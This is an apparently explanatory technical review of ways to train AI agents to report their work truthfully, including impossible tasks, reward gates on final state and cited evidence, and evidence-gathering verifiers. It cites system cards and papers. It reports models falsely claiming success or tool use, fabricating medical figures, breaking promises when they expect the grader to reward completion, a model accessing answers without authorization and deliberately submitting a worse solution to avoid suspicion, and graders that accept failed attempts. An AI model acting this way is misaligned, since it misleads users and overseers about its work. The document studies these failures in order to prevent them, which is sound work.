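A trainer can also make false claims easy to spot by setting tasks that the agent can't complete. If the trainer disables an agent's search tool and asks it to search the web, any report of a successful search must be false. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

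### How an impossible task exposes a false claim

Suppose a trainer asks an agent to run the date parser's tests but has deleted the program that runs them. The trainer knows in advance that no test can run, so the grader doesn't need logs to judge a claim that all 48 tests passed. It only has to check whether the agent admitted the failure in its final message.

The trainer also knows why the task failed, which is normally one of the hardest things to check, so a grader can tell whether the agent gave the right reason. An agent that blames a network outage for the missing program admits failure but still makes a false claim.

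Like a mismatch penalty, a reward for admitting failure gives GRPO something to learn from even when every attempt fails. (OpenAI doesn't say which reinforcement-learning algorithm it used.)

The method works only if the obstacle makes the claim false. An agent without the usual test program might install another or call the test functions directly, and then its report of passing tests could be true. An agent with a broken search tool may still answer correctly from memory, so a penalty should apply only to a false claim that it looked the answer up.

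Tasks that are just too large are riskier to use, because a better model may finish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation on some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, a few of which may be impossible. GPT-6 Astra legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. A grader that treated every claim of success as false would have penalized true reports of those solutions.

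### The three kinds of environment

OpenAI built its training environments around situations in which earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive.

| Environment | What OpenAI changed | Example of a claim that must be false |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | Added an obstacle the agent can't remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or made the task too large | "The program runs correctly on the graphics card" |
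| Broken tools | Disabled a tool such as a web browser, or made it return error codes | "I checked the company's website" |
| Underspecified requests | Removed something essential, such as the image that a question is about | "The chart shows a peak in 2019" |

(The example claims are illustrations.)

In its account of this training, OpenAI doesn't say whether a program or a language model graded the admissions, or whether the grader compared them with the tool-call log. If the grader's input labeled the task as impossible, the grader could have judged the final message alone, so the training may not have used evidence records.

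OpenAI also doesn't say how much reward an agent got for admitting it couldn't complete a task, compared with finishing one, or how the grader treated partly impossible tasks. An honest report on a partly impossible task has to separate what the agent finished from what it couldn't do. If an agent completed three of five steps and said only that the task was impossible, a grader that accepted any admission would reward it for understating its work.

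### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI compared GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, with o3, its previous reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

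These improvements are large, and in the coding tasks they appeared for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. But the models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the impossible tasks. The largest improvements were also on tests that closely resemble the training environments. The score on AbstentionBench, a benchmark that other researchers built from ill-posed and underspecified questions, improved by only nine percentage points.

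OpenAI also estimated how often the models deceive users in ordinary conversations. OpenAI used a monitor to check each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, in a large sample representative of real traffic. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's, a reduction of 56%. The reductions were larger, at 64–90%, in the tests of coding obstacles, broken tools and missing images.

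On an internal dataset, the monitor had an estimated precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Precision depends on how common deception is in the sample, so it could be lower in real traffic, where deception is rare. The monitor checks the model's reasoning for signs of deception, so it can miss false reports made by mistake. The 2.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-5-thinking's reports are false.

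### Later models

Among the models that followed, GPT-5.5 was less honest about an impossible task than two of its predecessors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave all three a programming task that can't be completed. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI does not explain the increase. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behavior.

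In simulations of its own coding work, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. It then found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty. These misrepresentations included false claims of completed actions, tool access, verification and work still running in the background. In an updated test with the search tool unavailable, Sol did not mention the problem in 77.8% of its final messages, compared with 1.6% for Astra.

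The 77.8% rate is far higher than GPT-5-thinking's 11% with broken browsing tools a year earlier. The tests are different, and OpenAI ran the later one without the standard instructions that discourage such deception in its products. Even so, the result suggests that training one model to admit a broken tool doesn't guarantee that its successors will do the same.

OpenAI also simulated 54,218 tasks from its internal coding work. A monitor flagged minor misbehavior, a category that includes overclaiming success, in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Astra was flagged less often for deception and concealed uncertainty, among other things. Its training included changes to everything from the initial training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so these improvements can't be attributed specifically to training on impossible tasks.

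### Independent tests with broken tools

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested GPT-5 and ten other models on 200 tasks with similar obstacles. Most of the tasks involved reading or downloading a file. The judge, also GPT-5, read the task, the relevant document and the agent's final response. An agent counted as honest if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer came from.

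| Obstacle | What the agent did | GPT-5 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | Gave an answer without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Gave an answer without saying so | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file without saying so | 42.5% | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Didn't report that the download failed | 72.5% | 72.1% |
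| The file doesn't exist online | Didn't report that the download failed | 0% | 60.7% |

GPT-5 was perfect when the file didn't exist, but close to average on three of the other four obstacles. GPT-4.1, an older model, concealed the broken file reader in only 27.5% of cases. In one example of such concealment, an agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner and found none, according to its log, but gave the user a specific number.

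Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training explains why GPT-5 behaved better in the download tasks. With no download tool, GPT-5 passed off a fabricated file as the real one in 5% of cases, compared with an average of 22.3%. It often wrote a substitute file but labeled it as synthetic. However, in 72.5% of these cases it did not mention that the download had failed.

The answer format may explain part of the problem. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no room to admit failure. In three other models, removing this requirement cut concealment by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the models not to guess and to report any problems cut it by 33 to 48 points, but 25–50% of responses still concealed the problem. These experiments did not include GPT-5, so the format's effect on its results is unknown. Trainers who use impossible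 tasks should include some with rigid answer formats and give the agent a way to report failure within those formats.

### Giving up on tasks that are possible

A model rewarded for admitting failure might start to declare difficult tasks impossible. To prevent this, a trainer can mix impossible tasks with solvable ones and reward the model for admitting failure only on the impossible ones.

Suppose half the tasks are impossible, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for admitting it can't complete one of them. On the solvable half, it gets 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. An agent that gives up on every task averages 0.5. If it instead tries every task, solves 40% of the solvable ones and admits failure on the rest, it averages 0.7, so trying is better as long as the agent can tell when it has failed. If it can't tell and always claims success, it averages only 0.2 and would do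 better by giving up. Agents therefore need a way to test their work during this training. A penalty for long attempts would also encourage giving up.

The deception tests in the GPT-5 card don't measure this problem. The AbstentionBench result is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks requests for unnecessary confirmation, a behavior that OpenAI had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classifies as deceptive. This is a little closer to the problem, because an agent that keeps asking for permission can avoid finishing its work, although it isn't claiming that the work is impossible.

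A model can also misbehave less because it does less. Astra worked around warnings in 15.0% of attempts when OpenAI gave it a simulated time budget of a year, compared with 17.2% when the budget was four minutes. OpenAI notes that the lower rate may reflect reduced engagement rather than greater compliance with the warnings.

A better test would pair each impossible task with a solvable version, for example the same question with a working search tool. The trainer could then report how often the model admits a real obstacle and how often it gives up when there is none.

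### Recognizing the impossible tasks

Paired tasks would also make it harder for a model to learn to spot impossible tasks by superficial signs, such as a missing image or an error code. These signs are conspicuous, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents already handle conspicuous faults much better than plausible wrong results. A model could learn to admit failure after an error code and still overclaim when its own work is incomplete, as in many of the cases Yang and colleagues collected.

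Models can also reason explicitly about whether a task is a test. OpenAI searched Astra's reasoning for thoughts about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored. On the very hard hacking problems, these thoughts were mostly about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

In a simulated research task from Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

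### Whether honesty depends on the grader

A model might admit failure only because it expects a grader to reward the admission. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using o3 checkpoints from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. The documents described situations much like OpenAI's impossible tasks, in which something blocks the work and the agent can either covertly break the rules or admit failure.

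In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

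The effect also appears to be specific to graders. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training.

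Training on impossible tasks can't easily remove a model's tendency to aim for reward. OpenAI wants models to admit failure on these tasks, and the grader rewards them for it, so a model that aims for reward will behave the same way as one that aims to be honest and receive the same score. The two would differ on tasks where they expect the grader to reward something else, such as a coding job where only passing tests seem to count.

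The study doesn't show that GPT-5's honesty works this way, because the o3 checkpoints it used had no safety training. The documents may also have affected more than the checkpoints' beliefs about the grader. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic that models consider graders and oversight. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

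A trainer could test for this by repeating the experiment on a model before and after training on impossible tasks. If the trained model still broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion, its honesty would depend on that belief. If it kept its promise under both beliefs, the training would have changed more than its expectations about the grader.

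## Rewards gated on final state or retrieved evidence

The trainer knows in advance which claims are false when a task is impossible, but on ordinary tasks the grader has to check each attempt. Two training experiments built such checks into the reward. One compares the records an agent changed with the records it should have changed. The other compares each claim in an agent's explanation with the source the agent cites for it. Both use a gate, a condition that an attempt must meet to earn all or most of its reward.

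### A tutor that updates the wrong records

In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent that works in a student's workspace, which holds course files, reminders, a log of learning events and a profile of what the student has mastered. Before training, the agent (the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B) taught well but kept bad records. An LLM judge approved the content in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%), but only 92 trials (51.1%) also passed the workspace checks.

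In one trial, a student asked for help with conditional probability and a handout to check their own understanding. The agent saved an accurate handout and then logged a learning event. The software updates the student's profile after every learning event, so the profile changed even though the student had submitted no work.

A rule about individual tool calls can't catch this error. The agent should log an event when the student submits new work, but not when the agent only explains something or when the log already contains the attempt. The checker therefore needs the starting state, the order of events and the final state. The training software takes a snapshot of the workspace at the start, after every tool call and at the end, so it also detects changes that the agent later reverses.

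| Check | Score | Example from a request for a study plan |
|---|---|---|
| Required changes, T | Share of the required reads and writes that the agent made | The plan exists at the requested path |
| Prerequisites, P | Share of the rules about order and procedure that the agent followed | The agent asked about the daily time budget before saving the plan |
| Protected records, C | 1 if the agent made any forbidden change, otherwise 0 | The agent left the reminders alone and didn't log the planned study as completed |

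Some profile changes are side effects of a valid learning event. The checker identifies them by replaying the software's update rules, so the agent isn't penalized for them.

The reward for an attempt is

R = (1 − C) × (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

J is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of the teaching. The judge has to cite saved files, records or tool results, and doesn't rely on what the agent claims to have done.

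Suppose a student asks for a three-day plan without giving a goal or a time budget, and the agent saves a plan without asking about either. With T at 1 and P and J at 0.5, the reward is 0.675. If the agent also logs the planned study as completed, C becomes 1 and the reward falls to 0, however good the plan is.

Wang and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, using eight attempts per task, and tested it on 60 separate tasks with three trials each.

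| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both the content and workspace checks | 92 of 180 | 145 of 180 |
| Passed the content check | 169 of 180 | 168 of 179 |
| Failed a check on required state | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Caused a forbidden side effect | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |

The overall success rate, weighted by task category, rose from 51.5% to 80.7%. The content pass rate didn't change, so nearly all the gain came from better record-keeping.

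The agent mostly learned when not to write. On tasks that called only for an explanation, its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 trials. On diagnostic tasks, where it has to update some records and leave others alone, it stayed at 12 out of 30. In one, a student returned to a Python program that miscounted duplicates. The trained agent explained the bug correctly but updated the student's profile without first reading the student's earlier records. Another model, InnoSpark 3.1, read the records before making the same two kinds of write, and passed. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, which makes reading before updating harder to learn than not updating.

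They trained only one model with this reward and didn't remove its parts one at a time. The experiment therefore shows that the whole reward works, but not how much the gate contributes.

### When several end states are correct

A simpler check requires the final state to match a reference exactly. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to train models on tasks that take several tool calls. The reward is the product of two scores, each 0 or 1. The state score is 1 only if the final state is identical to the one the reference solution produces. The action score is 1 only if the agent made every essential call in the reference solution with the right arguments, in any order.

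In their example, the agent has to move `report.csv` to an archive folder and delete `temp.log`. An agent that deletes the log and then moves the report gets a reward of 1. If it does both and then creates a new `temp.log`, it gets 0 because the final state still contains that file. It also gets 0 if it moves the report but never deletes the log.

The action score can be 0 for good work. An agent could copy the report into the archive and delete the original, which leaves the same files as moving it. The agent would get 0 under the published rule because it never called the move command.

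The state score has a similar problem when a task has more than one acceptable result. If a user asks for any morning flight under $300 and three flights qualify, the reference database contains a booking for only one of them. Requiring an exact match would penalize an agent that booked either of the others and reported it truthfully.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ENVFACTORY* that neither a reference list of calls nor a final database state is enough to determine whether an attempt is correct. Agents can, for example, make independent lookups in a different order from the reference or ask for a different number of search results. Their reward adds scores for matching the reference calls and the final state, then subtracts a penalty for unnecessarily long sequences. Weighting the two scores equally worked best on a tool-use benchmark, and using either alone did worse. But a sum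 gives partial credit to an agent that makes the expected calls and still leaves the system in the wrong state.

Wang and colleagues have a better solution for tasks with several correct results. They list what must be true at the end and what must not change, and leave the rest to the agent, but each task needs its own list. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent write the checkers, but the checkers can be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

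Official graders can be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench on attempts they had built to be right or wrong. On 33 tasks, the grader accepted at least one attempt that skipped a step or got an argument slightly wrong. On another 24, all in the airline domain, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of those, the grader checks nothing else, so an agent that did nothing and told the customer a refund was on its way would get full marks.

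### A false report about good work

A good state check catches false claims of success, even convincing ones. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to turn off a user's automatic email replies. The agent stored text in a field that should hold true or false, and the software treats any non-empty text as true, so the replies stayed on. The agent reported success and quoted the stored value and the time of the update as evidence. Only a check of both the value and its type reveals the error.

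Zhang and colleagues give the database priority over the agent's messages whenever both are relevant to a requirement. They added this rule after some machine-written checkers accepted attempts in which the conversation contradicted the database.

But the rule only determines whether the agent did the work. Suppose the agent in the file example moves the report, deletes the log, and tells the user, "I checked `temp.log` for errors before deleting it and found none." It never opened the log. The final state is correct and both required calls are present, so the reward is 1, the same as for an agent that told the truth. Comparing final states more carefully wouldn't help, because reading a file doesn't change it. To catch the false claim, the grader would have to compare the agent's claim with the tool-call log.

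The tutoring reward has much the same gap. T, P and C depend on the agent's actions. The judge reads the conversation and might mark down a false statement, but it mainly grades the teaching, and its score makes up at most 30% of the reward. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the agent's accounts of its work became more accurate.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the final database with a reference in all 507 of its cases. It also checks the agent's final response in only 30 of them, for requirements that can't be verified from the database. In the other 477, a false statement in that response does not affect the agent's score.

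### A gate on cited evidence

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) apply a gate to the text the model writes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions after searching clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. Before answering, the model writes a summary of the evidence in which each claim should cite a search result. These claims are about medicine, not the agent's own actions, but a grader could check a work report the same way if its claims cited tool results.

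Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples with well-supported claims, then continued with reinforcement learning under different rewards.

| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward with the faithfulness gate | 75.1% | 4.7% |

A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited sources supports it. Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but its explanations less reliable. A model twice the size showed the same pattern, with fabrication rates of 15.2%, 30.5% and 4.3%.

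One question concerned a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. Both reinforcement-trained models recommended the right drugs. The model rewarded only for correct answers retrieved one guideline, then claimed from memory that one of the drugs reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model received no penalty for the false statistic because its recommendation was correct.

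The gate works in three steps:

1. A small language model estimates the probability that each cited source supports the claim, and the claim gets the highest of these probabilities. A claim with no citation gets 0.
2. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score is the average of the claim scores. If even one doesn't, the faithfulness score is −0.5.
3. The model gets credit for a correct answer only if the faithfulness score is positive.

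Because every claim has to pass, the model can't make up for an unsupported claim by adding well-supported ones. The full reward also includes half the faithfulness score, a small bonus for relevant searches and a small penalty for each search. If the model makes three relevant searches and all its claims pass with an average score of 0.9, it gets 1.61 for a correct answer and 0.61 for a wrong one. If one claim fails, it gets −0.09 whether the answer is right or wrong.

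The gate is stricter than a penalty for contradicted claims, because it also punishes claims that the cited sources neither support nor contradict. A claim that the model correctly remembers counts as fabricated if its citation doesn't support it. This is reasonable when the model can search again or leave the claim out. In a work report, the same rule would punish an agent for truthfully reporting something that the log didn't record.

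GPT-5.5 measured the fabrication rates, so the improvement doesn't come just from fooling the small model used in training. Two physicians checked a sample of 300 cited claims and found a similar gap, with 29.9% unsupported for the model trained only on correct answers and 5.2% for the gated one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. It also can't detect whether the evidence influenced the answer. A model could answer from memory, then find a source that agrees, and every claim would pass. To look for this, they replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points for the gated model but by only 5.2 for the model trained on correct answers alone. The gated model therefore seems to rely more on what it retrieves, even though its reward doesn't measure this directly.

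### Gating compared with subtracting

The basic penalty formula subtracts λ for each contradicted claim. A gate instead keeps the full task reward if the report has no contradicted claims and sets it to 0 if it has any. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier group of four attempts at the date bug, with λ at 0.2. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in parentheses.

| Attempt | Contradicted claims | Subtraction | Gate | Both |
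|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fixed, true report | 0 | 1.0 (+0.70) | 1 (+0.75) | 1.0 (+0.95) |
| 2: fixed, false report | 1 | 0.8 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.25) | −0.2 (−0.25) |
| 3: not fixed, true report | 0 | 0.0 (−0.30) | 0 (−0.25) | 0.0 (−0.05) |
| 4: not fixed, false report | 3 | −0.6 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.25) | −0.6 (−0.65) |

Subtraction still reinforces attempt 2, including its false sentence. Raising λ doesn't help, because the group average falls as fast as attempt 2's reward. If λ goes above 0.5, the honest failure in attempt 3 also gets a positive advantage.

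The gate makes attempt 2's advantage negative, but training then discourages the correct repair along with the false sentence. The gate also gives an honest failure the same reward as a failure with three false claims. If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and GRPO has no learning signal, whereas subtraction still gives a higher reward to the attempts that admit failure.

Using both methods avoids most of these problems. Only the honest success gets a positive advantage, and the honest failure does much better than the dishonest one. The reward in MedAgent-R1 also combines a gate with an added score. Chen and colleagues found that 28.5% of claims were fabricated with neither part, 12.8% with the added score alone, and 4.7% with both.

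A mistake by the checker also does more harm under a gate. If the checker wrongly flags one claim in attempt 1, subtraction lowers that reward from 1 to 0.8, while the gate lowers it to 0 and leaves the whole group without a training signal. A gate can be too harsh even when the flag is correct, since some of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues found were minor errors, such as a wrong count. The tutoring reward uses its gate only for a short list of serious changes and gives partial credit for everything else. A trainer could similarly use a gate for false claims that tests passed and a small subtraction for wrong counts.

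Experiments with a different training goal, shorter answers, give some support to gates. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that when they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, models quickly shortened their answers but got worse at the tasks, whatever the penalty's weight. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor avoided this. Their explanation is that a subtracted penalty affects the advantage even when all the task rewards in a group are equal, so a model can gain by improving length alone. With multiplication, it gains only if it succeeds at the task.

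An agent under a mismatch penalty can take a similar shortcut and avoid every penalty by reporting almost nothing. But the property that Li and colleagues criticize also lets an agent learn to admit failure when every attempt fails. Their result is therefore a reason to watch for empty reports, but not to stop subtracting penalties. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trains models to write problem-solving programs, also found that a graded penalty for breaking constraints did worse than a hard gate, though neither this experiment nor the one by Li and colleagues concerned honesty.

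Summing reward terms has another side effect if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that changing one term's weight then also changes the relative influence of the others. To avoid this, it normalizes each term separately before summing them.

### Scoring only the agent's actions

A trainer could also leave the report out of the reward entirely. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) comes close to this in a simulated cyberattack on a company. The agent reads logs and emails, some of which contain instructions planted by the attacker. It can isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit a report. It gains 1 point for each correct containment action and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a limit. Only actions the agent carried out count, so claiming to have isolated a computer earns nothing.

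(A separate term scores how well the agent identifies the details of the attack, so OpenSec doesn't ignore the agent's conclusions. This term subtracts 0.5 for each unknown detail, which could encourage guessing.)

A program can score actions without interpreting any text, so an agent can't raise its score with persuasive wording, and the grader can't penalize a true sentence by misreading it. Counting actions also exposes errors that a polished incident report could hide. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek took containment action in all 40 test episodes, and in 90–97% of them at least one action was wrong. In a real company, such mistakes could shut down services unrelated to the attack.

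The reward gives the agent no reason to describe its actions accurately, but the security team still has to know which computers the agent isolated and why. In a preliminary training run with a small model, the agent submitted a report in only 25% of episodes. Barnes takes this as a sign of problems with the reward. The run doesn't show what happens when a reward ignores reports completely, because its reward included the term for identifying the attack.

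MedAgent-R1 provides stronger evidence, since fabrication nearly doubled when the reward ignored the explanations. Training still affects a report that the reward ignores, because the report's tokens receive the same advantage as the rest of the attempt. To prevent this, a trainer would have to exclude those tokens from the update, as Wang and colleagues do with tool results. Even then, training on the actions could change the reports.

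The argument for ignoring the agent's report when scoring the task is convincing, since a claim should never substitute for a completed action. But the reward can still include a separate penalty for false claims. Because that penalty can only lower the reward, an agent can't use its report to earn more than its work deserves.

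## Evidence the agent selects and evidence the grader gathers

A reward that depends on the final state needs evidence about that state after every attempt. In apps with graphical interfaces, the proof may be on a screen that the agent has already left or in a file that no screenshot shows. Two systems divide the work of finding it differently. Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSnap*, trained the agent to pick a few snapshots that prove it finished, and a judge sees only those. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a separate verifier to operate the interface after the agent stops. (It shares its name with the system from Google and the University of Hong Kong that labels evidence as attested or asserted, but the two are unrelated.)

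### An agent that picks its own proof

SmartSnap's agent operates Android apps by tapping, swiping and typing, and reads each screen as text. When it finishes, it submits a closing message and the IDs of one to three earlier tool calls. Software copies those calls and their results for the judge, so the agent chooses the evidence but can't rewrite it.

The agent can also take extra steps just to produce better evidence. For example, when it installs a browser extension, the confirmation box disappears, which is weak evidence that the installation succeeded. The agent can then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar and submit that screen instead.

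The judge, DeepSeek-R1, must treat anything the evidence doesn't show as not having happened. It assesses each submission three times, and the task counts as complete if at least two assessments agree that it is. The agent gets 0.2 for relevant evidence, another 0.8 if the task counts as complete, and −1 for a formatting error.

On AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 10.1% with prompting alone, 26.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 36.2% after reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 18.1% to 34.8%. A different judge scored these tests from the full trajectories, so the gains don't come just from learning what the training judge accepts. But Cai and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with a judge that reads everything, so it is unclear how much the evidence selection contributed.

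By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per attempt. This should make judging much cheaper, although Cai and colleagues give no token counts or prices.

The reward encourages an agent that has failed to claim success, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants honest reports. The agent's instructions forbid it to call a task impossible, and the judge must fail any attempt in which the agent admits failure. An agent that has failed gets 0.2 for relevant evidence whether or not it admits the failure, but if it claims success, it may also get the other 0.8. A trainer could change how the reward treats admitted failure and still have the agent select evidence.

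### A verifier that operates the interface

VeriCUA divides verification between two models and trains only one of them, a small model called the Judge. The Judge decides what to check and when to stop, and the second model, the Probe, carries out the checks.

1. The Judge reads the task, the agent's list of actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
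2. If every criterion is satisfied, or any is violated, the Judge gives its verdict.
3. Otherwise the Probe takes up to 15 steps in the live interface to look for evidence on the unresolved criteria.
4. The Judge updates the criteria and can send the Probe back once more.

In one task, every slide in a presentation needed speaker notes. The trained Judge asked the Probe to find a slide without notes, because one such slide would prove the task incomplete. GPT-5.4, in the same role, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

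During training, the Judge's reward depends on whether its verdict matches the benchmark's own grader and whether it used the Probe:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when probing is worthwhile. If the Judge is right from the screenshots with probability q, its average reward for stopping is 1.7q − 0.7. If probing always led to the right verdict, the reward for probing would be 0.7, so the Judge should stop only when q is above about 82%. If probing were right 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 76%.

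The Judge learns to guess because the −1 for an unresolved verdict is a larger penalty than the one for a wrong guess. This suits a mismatch penalty poorly, since a claim that nobody can settle should stay undetermined. Google's VeriCUA can abstain. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it decided 78% of attempts and was right on 88.7% of those. It accepted 13.9% of failed attempts, compared with 27.9% for a judge that made a single pass over the supplied observations.

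The trained VeriCUA was tested on three benchmarks, with these rates of agreement with the official graders:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| Same model, prompted only | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

The trained Judge also needed about 48–60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4, not counting the Judges' own tokens. On OSWorld, where it was trained, lower token use is its main advantage, because the two Judges are almost equally accurate. Without probing, the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld fell to 74.1%, so looking at the live interface added about eight percentage points.

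A closer analysis covers 33 OSWorld cases in which the recording lacked the deciding evidence but the Probe could still reach it. With the trained Judge, 61.9% of the Probe's actions went toward evidence that bore on the task, compared with 47.6% when GPT-5.4 gave the instructions. Aimless scrolling and waiting made up 5.5% of actions with the trained Judge and 16.2% with GPT-5.4. Because these figures compare two models, they don't measure how much training improved either one. They also don't measure how often the verdicts were right.

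One of these checks was whether the Presenter Console setting was off. The trained Judge's instruction included the menu path, Tools and then Options, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. With an instruction that omitted the path, the Probe took nine steps and never found it.

VeriCUA then supplied the reward for training an agent. The agent solved 123 of 280 tasks in at least one of four tries before training and 132 afterwards. When the untrained Judge supplied the training rewards instead, the agent solved 128. These differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run.

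A verifier with access to the environment can still reward many false successes because it rarely checks it. In the log of that run, the Judge tried to use the Probe on only 4.3% of attempts, so nearly all the rewards were based on the list of actions and the last screenshots. Its verdicts disagreed with the official grader 18.6% of the time, but it rejected only 4.6% of successful attempts, so at least 13% of all attempts must have been failures that it accepted.

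### Why let the agent choose, and why not

The best argument for letting the agent choose the evidence is that it has already seen where the proof is. For example, it can capture the screen that showed a saved expense before the app closes or the environment shuts down.

Most of a trajectory is also irrelevant to the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labeled 96 web-agent trajectories by hand and found that only 3.1 of the average 12.3 steps were needed to verify the answer. A judge that reads three steps instead of twelve needs less compute and has less irrelevant text to misinterpret. But selection can lose evidence even when there is no incentive to mislead. The language model that HANSEL uses to select the relevant pages found 86.3% of them.

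The best argument against letting the agent choose what the judge sees is that the agent earns the reward. Reinforcement learning favors whichever selection the judge accepts most often, which may not be the most informative one. A grader that gathers its own evidence can also find errors the agent missed. Sun and colleagues tested a verifier that runs its own procedures on 445 attempts at command-line tasks, and it agreed with the official results more often than the strongest LLM judge did. The verifier saves any counterexample it finds in executable form, so a person who doubts the verdict can run it again.

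A trainer could combine the two approaches by having the grader open the live app at the place the agent names, then look for a counterexample elsewhere. In the Presenter Console case, finding the setting took two steps when the location was known, and the search failed when it wasn't. An agent that had changed the setting could have supplied the location.

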